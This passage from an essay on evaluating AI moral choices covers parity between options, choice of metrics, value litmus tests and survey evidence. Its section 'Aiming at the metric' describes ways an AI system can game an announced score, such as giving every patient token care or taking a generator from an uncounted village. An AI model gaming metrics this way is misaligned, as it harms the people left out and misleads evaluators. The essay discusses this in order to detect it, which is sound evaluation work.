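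Adding a row or column would not help if the system denied the estate a generator because of the residents' religion. The fault would be in the system's reason, and another system could have made the same choice for a good reason.

### Luck and bad reasons

A system that chose at random among the town's 15 options would pick the one with the lowest summed harm one time in 15. Testing the system on more cases makes this kind of luck less likely, since the chance of randomly picking the best of 15 options five times in a row is 1 in 759,375. A reckless choice can also turn out well, so the evaluator should score the harm the system could have expected from what it knew.

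A system can rank well for bad reasons, no matter how many cases it is tested on. Suppose it always favors the sites that pay the most for electricity. If those are the hospital and the industrial park, it will choose (2,0,2) and get a percentile of 100 on summed harm. The evaluator can catch this by changing a fact that shouldn't matter, such as making the estate pay the most while keeping the harms the same. A system with good reasons will stick to its choice. The evaluator should also change a fact that does matter, such as adding residents who depend on electrically powered breathing machines, and check that the system responds.

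Comparing what a system writes with what it does also helps. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) had language models set prices in simulated markets where demand kept changing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the changes closely in 10 of 12 markets, and its notes included estimates of how fast demand was drifting and where demand stood in its cycle. GPT-5 followed the changes less well, and its notes focused more on trying nearby prices. This match between notes and behaviour is some evidence that the notes describe how the models chose prices. Fish and colleagues had to assume that the notes did so in harder tasks, where they could not make this comparison.

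### Options that no metric can rank

Every metric in the town either ranks one of two options above the other or gives them the same score. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that some pairs of options are neither ordered nor tied. She imagines somebody who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the taster may still find the pie with whipped cream no tastier than the sorbet, so the sorbet and the plain pie can't have been equally tasty.

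Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that they differ in kind but are in the same neighborhood of value. They are still comparable, since a thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie. Two options that are each on a par with a third may not be on a par with each other. The sorbet is on a par with both the pie with cream and the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. No single list from best to worst can represent all three facts.

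In the town, (2,0,2) and (1,2,1) may be on a par. One saves two more lives, and the other lets 300 people stay at home. Somebody who thinks neither is better will probably not change their mind if (1,2,1) leads to 699 evacuations instead of 700.

A few philosophers think hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better, a view Wang mentions and rejects. If these philosophers are right, a complete ranking exists, but that doesn't help the evaluator find it.

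Even the dominance check can go wrong when options are on a par. Chang points out that if two careers are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one need not be better overall. Suppose a patient would lose their sight under one option and their hearing under another. An evaluator who enters 0.6 for both losses has recorded them as equal. If the second option also saves industry a dollar, it will appear to dominate the first, although the two losses may be on a par rather than equal.

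The check also cannot identify hard choices. Wang explains that two undominated options may be equally good, or one may be far better. Wang proposes that an AI agent could contain many scoring rules with slightly different weights and treat a choice as hard when the rules disagree about which option is best. This builds on the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who hold that a choice is hard when it is permissible to prefer either option. Wang offers the proposal as a concept and has not tested it.

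An evaluator can use the same idea. Suppose reasonable people would give the estate between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as each of the other parties. Then (2,0,2) has a lower summed harm than (1,2,1) for weights below 1.333 and a higher one for weights above that. Sparing one more resident from evacuation moves the crossing point only to 1.329, so which option has the lower summed harm still depends on which reasonable weight is used, as Chang's example would suggest. Across the full range of weights, the percentile of (2,0,2) runs from 93 to 100 and that of (1,2,1) from 79 to 100. These ranges overlap, and the evaluator has no good reason to say that a system that chose one option has better judgement than a system that chose the other.

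Chang would want more than a range. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper, says that forcing a ranking on such options distorts value. She advises people facing a hard choice to commit to one of the options, which she says creates a new reason to choose it. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that the machine should therefore recognize hard choices so that people can take part in them. She accepts a coin toss when the options are uncertain or truly can't be compared, but says that two options being on a par doesn't make it permissible to toss a coin between them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her publicly funded project to build AI systems based on these ideas.

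In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a similar conclusion about fairness. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces success to a single number. If two conceptions of fairness are on a par, no calculation can pick the right one, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

Wang is more relaxed. Picking at random seems fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but not for someone torn between joining a war and caring for their mother. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang's position seems more workable for an evaluator. Whether a system should have stopped to ask depends on what was at stake and how much time it had.

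### Aiming at the metric

A system that knows how it will be scored can aim for a high score, which is a problem if the metric leaves out something that matters. In the hospital debates run by Chaki and colleagues, a need counted as fully met if the patient received any help at all, so a system could score well by giving every patient one hour of nursing without caring for anyone properly. In the town example, a system could borrow a generator from a village that isn't in the table, and the score wouldn't count the village's loss.

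An evaluator can guard against gaming by announcing one metric and also scoring the choice on hidden ones, or by measuring harm to parties that the prompt mentions but the announced metric ignores. A lower score on the hidden metrics doesn't prove that the system was gaming the test, because valid metrics can conflict with each other.

Ties between options give a cleaner test. Suppose the evaluator announces that it will score choices by worst-group harm and offers only (2,0,2) and (0,0,4), which tie on that metric although eight more people die under (0,0,4). A system that attends only to its score has no reason to prefer either. If the AI often picks (0,0,4), its high ranks elsewhere are weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is scoring it.

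Announcing the metric is not always a mistake, though. It depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Competence, values and noticing a conflict

A system might rank low because it couldn't find a better option, gave more weight to other harms, or didn't notice that the decision involved a tradeoff. One prompt isn't enough to tell which.

| To measure | Put in the prompt | Compare the answers with |
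|---|---|---|
| Competence at finding good options | The facts and the metric | The full ranking under that metric |
| The values a system reveals | The facts, with no metric | The rankings under several metrics |
| The ability to see that values conflict | Hard and easy pairs, and a way to answer that neither option is better | Which pairs are hard |

Fish and colleagues built the first two designs into what they call litmus tests. In one, a model repeatedly assigns tasks to workers and can favor efficiency or equality. The main score records which one the model favors when it isn't told how to weigh them. A reliability score shows whether that preference is consistent, and a competency score shows how well the model does at the same task, or a very similar one, when given a single goal.

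The scores should be read together. If a model's competency score is low, its main score is weak evidence of its values, as with the models that rarely found an equal split even when asked for one. A model can also be consistent but incompetent, for example if it always gives tasks to the first worker on the list.

The tests covered models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The newer ones were generally more competent and more consistent, so their choices are better evidence of their values. Changing the wording or order of the allocation problems affected the models' answers, but rewording the prompt in 36 ways had little effect on a related test of patience. Models that leaned towards equality also showed more bias in favor of the Democratic Party in two separate evaluations. This suggests that the test measured something broader than a habit of assigning tasks, though it doesn't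 show what caused the link.

Asking a model to adopt a value mainly tests its competence, as a direct instruction does, and doesn't reveal the model's own values. Hosseini and Khanna used both kinds of prompt. One told models to produce an allocation with some property, such as the highest total utility, and the other told them that they "cared" about that property. The results were much the same.

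There is no standard way yet to check whether a system detects a conflict. Asking the same question many times and seeing whether the answers split evenly is not enough, because, as Wang points out about similar measures, an even split could just as well come from uncertainty or from options that are exactly as good as each other.

Chang's example suggests a better test. The evaluator states all the relevant facts and asks for three comparisons among option A, option B, and A+, a slightly improved version of A.

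- If the system finds neither of A and B better, neither of A+ and B better, and A+ better than A, its answers fit a hard choice.
- If it finds neither of A and B better but prefers A+ to B, it is treating A and B as equal.
- If it can't tell that A+ is better than A, it has missed the improvement, and its other answers mean little.

The test also needs easy pairs, including some with a dominated option, or a system that calls every pair hard would pass. To choose the hard pairs, the evaluator should ask people whether they found the choice hard as well as what they chose, because a panel may split evenly even though every member finds the case easy. Wang doubts that many respondents could tell a hard choice from a tie or from plain uncertainty, and would also object that a language model may only be predicting what people say about such cases. Accurate prediction may be enough for an evaluator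 who wants to know whether a system will refer the right decisions to a person.

### Who should choose the metric

In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that economists could legitimately work out the consequences of value judgments they didn't share. That leaves the judgments to society, but society rarely supplies them in a usable form. Manski says economists have had to guess them, and describes the formulas in his own research as "pragmatic". He based them partly on a guess about what society values and partly on some evidence about people's preferences, while trying to keep the mathematics manageable.

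The answer can depend on these guesses. Climate economists use a discount rate to set how much a future loss counts today. At 1% a year, a loss of $1 million in a century counts as about $370,000 now, and at 4% it counts as about $20,000. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for fast, deep cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a high one and called for slow, moderate cuts. Researchers choose the rate based on how much they think future generations matter and how they expect the economy to grow.

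We can't learn which metric people want by watching how they behave. Manski proves that, under certain assumptions, people who care about equality make the same everyday choices as people who don't, because no individual can noticeably change the overall distribution. The two groups might still choose very different policies if they were in charge.

The alternative is to ask them, but they will disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine their answers. Manski notes that this requires another metric, which people could also disagree about. Even people who all say they want equality may want incompatible things. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in another. Treating half of each group cures 40% of the first and 20% of the second. To cure equal shares, a hospital would have to treat the second group at twice the rate of the first.

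The regress has to stop somewhere, and it should stop with a body that answers to the people affected, such as a hospital board or an energy regulator. That body should choose the metric before it sees which system does best. The system's developer is a poor choice, because a company whose model gave all four generators to the hospital could report the model's percentile of 100 on the lexical ordering and leave out its percentile of 14 on summed harm.

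### What people endorse

Surveys can inform that body's choice. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to pick the best compromise among three proposals that would each help three equally large groups. In one case, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another cut it by $51 for everybody. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger Nash product (132,651 to 10,201).

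When the Nash product and the sum ranked different options highest and people saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the Nash product. People favored the product whether the chart showed the sum as an area or the product as a volume. They also favored the option with the highest product over the one that was best for the worst-off group when the two differed.

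The metrics disagreed in 17% of randomly generated cases but in only 0.7% to 1.5% of cases from three existing datasets, including one of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Moore and colleagues describe these figures as ballpark estimates, because they depend heavily on how each dataset turns values into numbers.

They also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, which favored the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the simpler set of cases, it usually did no better than chance at picking the proposal that both metrics ranked first, though it did beat chance in the randomly generated set. Anyone who looked only at cases where the metrics disagreed would have credited GPT-4 with a moral preference without checking that it could handle the easy cases.

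*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) used a gentler problem, in which a hotel manager must choose one drink to serve to two guests with different tastes. In one example, one drink would give the guests 5 and 8 units of enjoyment, and another would give them 4 and 11. In each version of the task, 33 to 36 people made 20 such choices each.

Helping the worse-off guest explained people's choices best, whether the manager was a person or a robot. But when people imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, their choices fitted the highest total about as well as the best result for the worse-off guest. In later experiments with several rounds of drinks, people helped whichever guest would be worse off over all the rounds combined. This supports ranking whole policies as well as single decisions.

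Gates and colleagues didn't test the Nash product, so we can't simply say that one study supports the Nash product and the other supports the worst-group metric. In their example, the Nash product favors the drink with the higher total, 44 to 40. Asking for the "best compromise" may also steer people towards an option that gives everybody something. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the highest total to the best result for the worst-off.

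Both studies surveyed people in the United States about benefits, so neither shows how people would weigh deaths against evacuations. They do suggest that many people would consider summed harm alone the wrong metric for decisions about others, though a survey can't show whether those people are right.

### Letting users pick the indicators

A system can let its users choose how to assess proposals instead of settling on one metric. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers, designed around needs expressed by United Nations staff and partners. A language model first proposes people whom a policy would affect, each with a background and a set of values. Language models then play these people in a structured debate, where an objection stands if nobody answers it. The tool then assesses each proposal by several sets of values or indicators that the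 user can select, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

If the debate ends without agreement, KITA AI reports the disagreement and the reasons for each position instead of taking a majority vote. This suits decisions that depend on values better than a forced consensus. But the tool doesn't list every option or compute a percentile. The proposals come from the debate, so a good option that no character suggests never gets a score.

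Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe their system as "a deliberation-support tool, not a decision procedure". The characters have the biases of the models used to simulate them, so their debate can't replace consulting real people. If the tool leaves out an affected group at the start, no later stage can add it. Users can also pick indicators that make their preferred policy look better, which is a good reason to record the choice before running the debate.

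### What to report

An evaluator who publishes a rank should publish the following with it.

- How they built the option set, which options they left out, and whether it includes lotteries or unused resources.
- The harm table in its original units, with the baseline, the source of each number and the likely size of the errors.
- How they scaled the harms, and whether removing or adding options changes the scale.
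- Every metric they used, who chose it, and whether that happened before anyone saw the results.
- Whether the chosen option was permissible and undominated, stated separately from its rank.
- The percentile under each metric, the regret where the metric produces numbers, and the range of both across reasonable weights.
- Any rights, promises or procedures that they treated as limits, which limit takes priority in a conflict, and which ones they could not include.
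- The full prompt, including whether it stated the metric, and how well the system did when given a single goal.
- The number of cases, runs, orders and wordings, with the spread and the worst results as well as the average.
- What the system did when they changed a fact that should have mattered, and when they changed one that should not.
- How often the system said that neither option was better or passed the decision to a person, counted separately for hard and easy cases.
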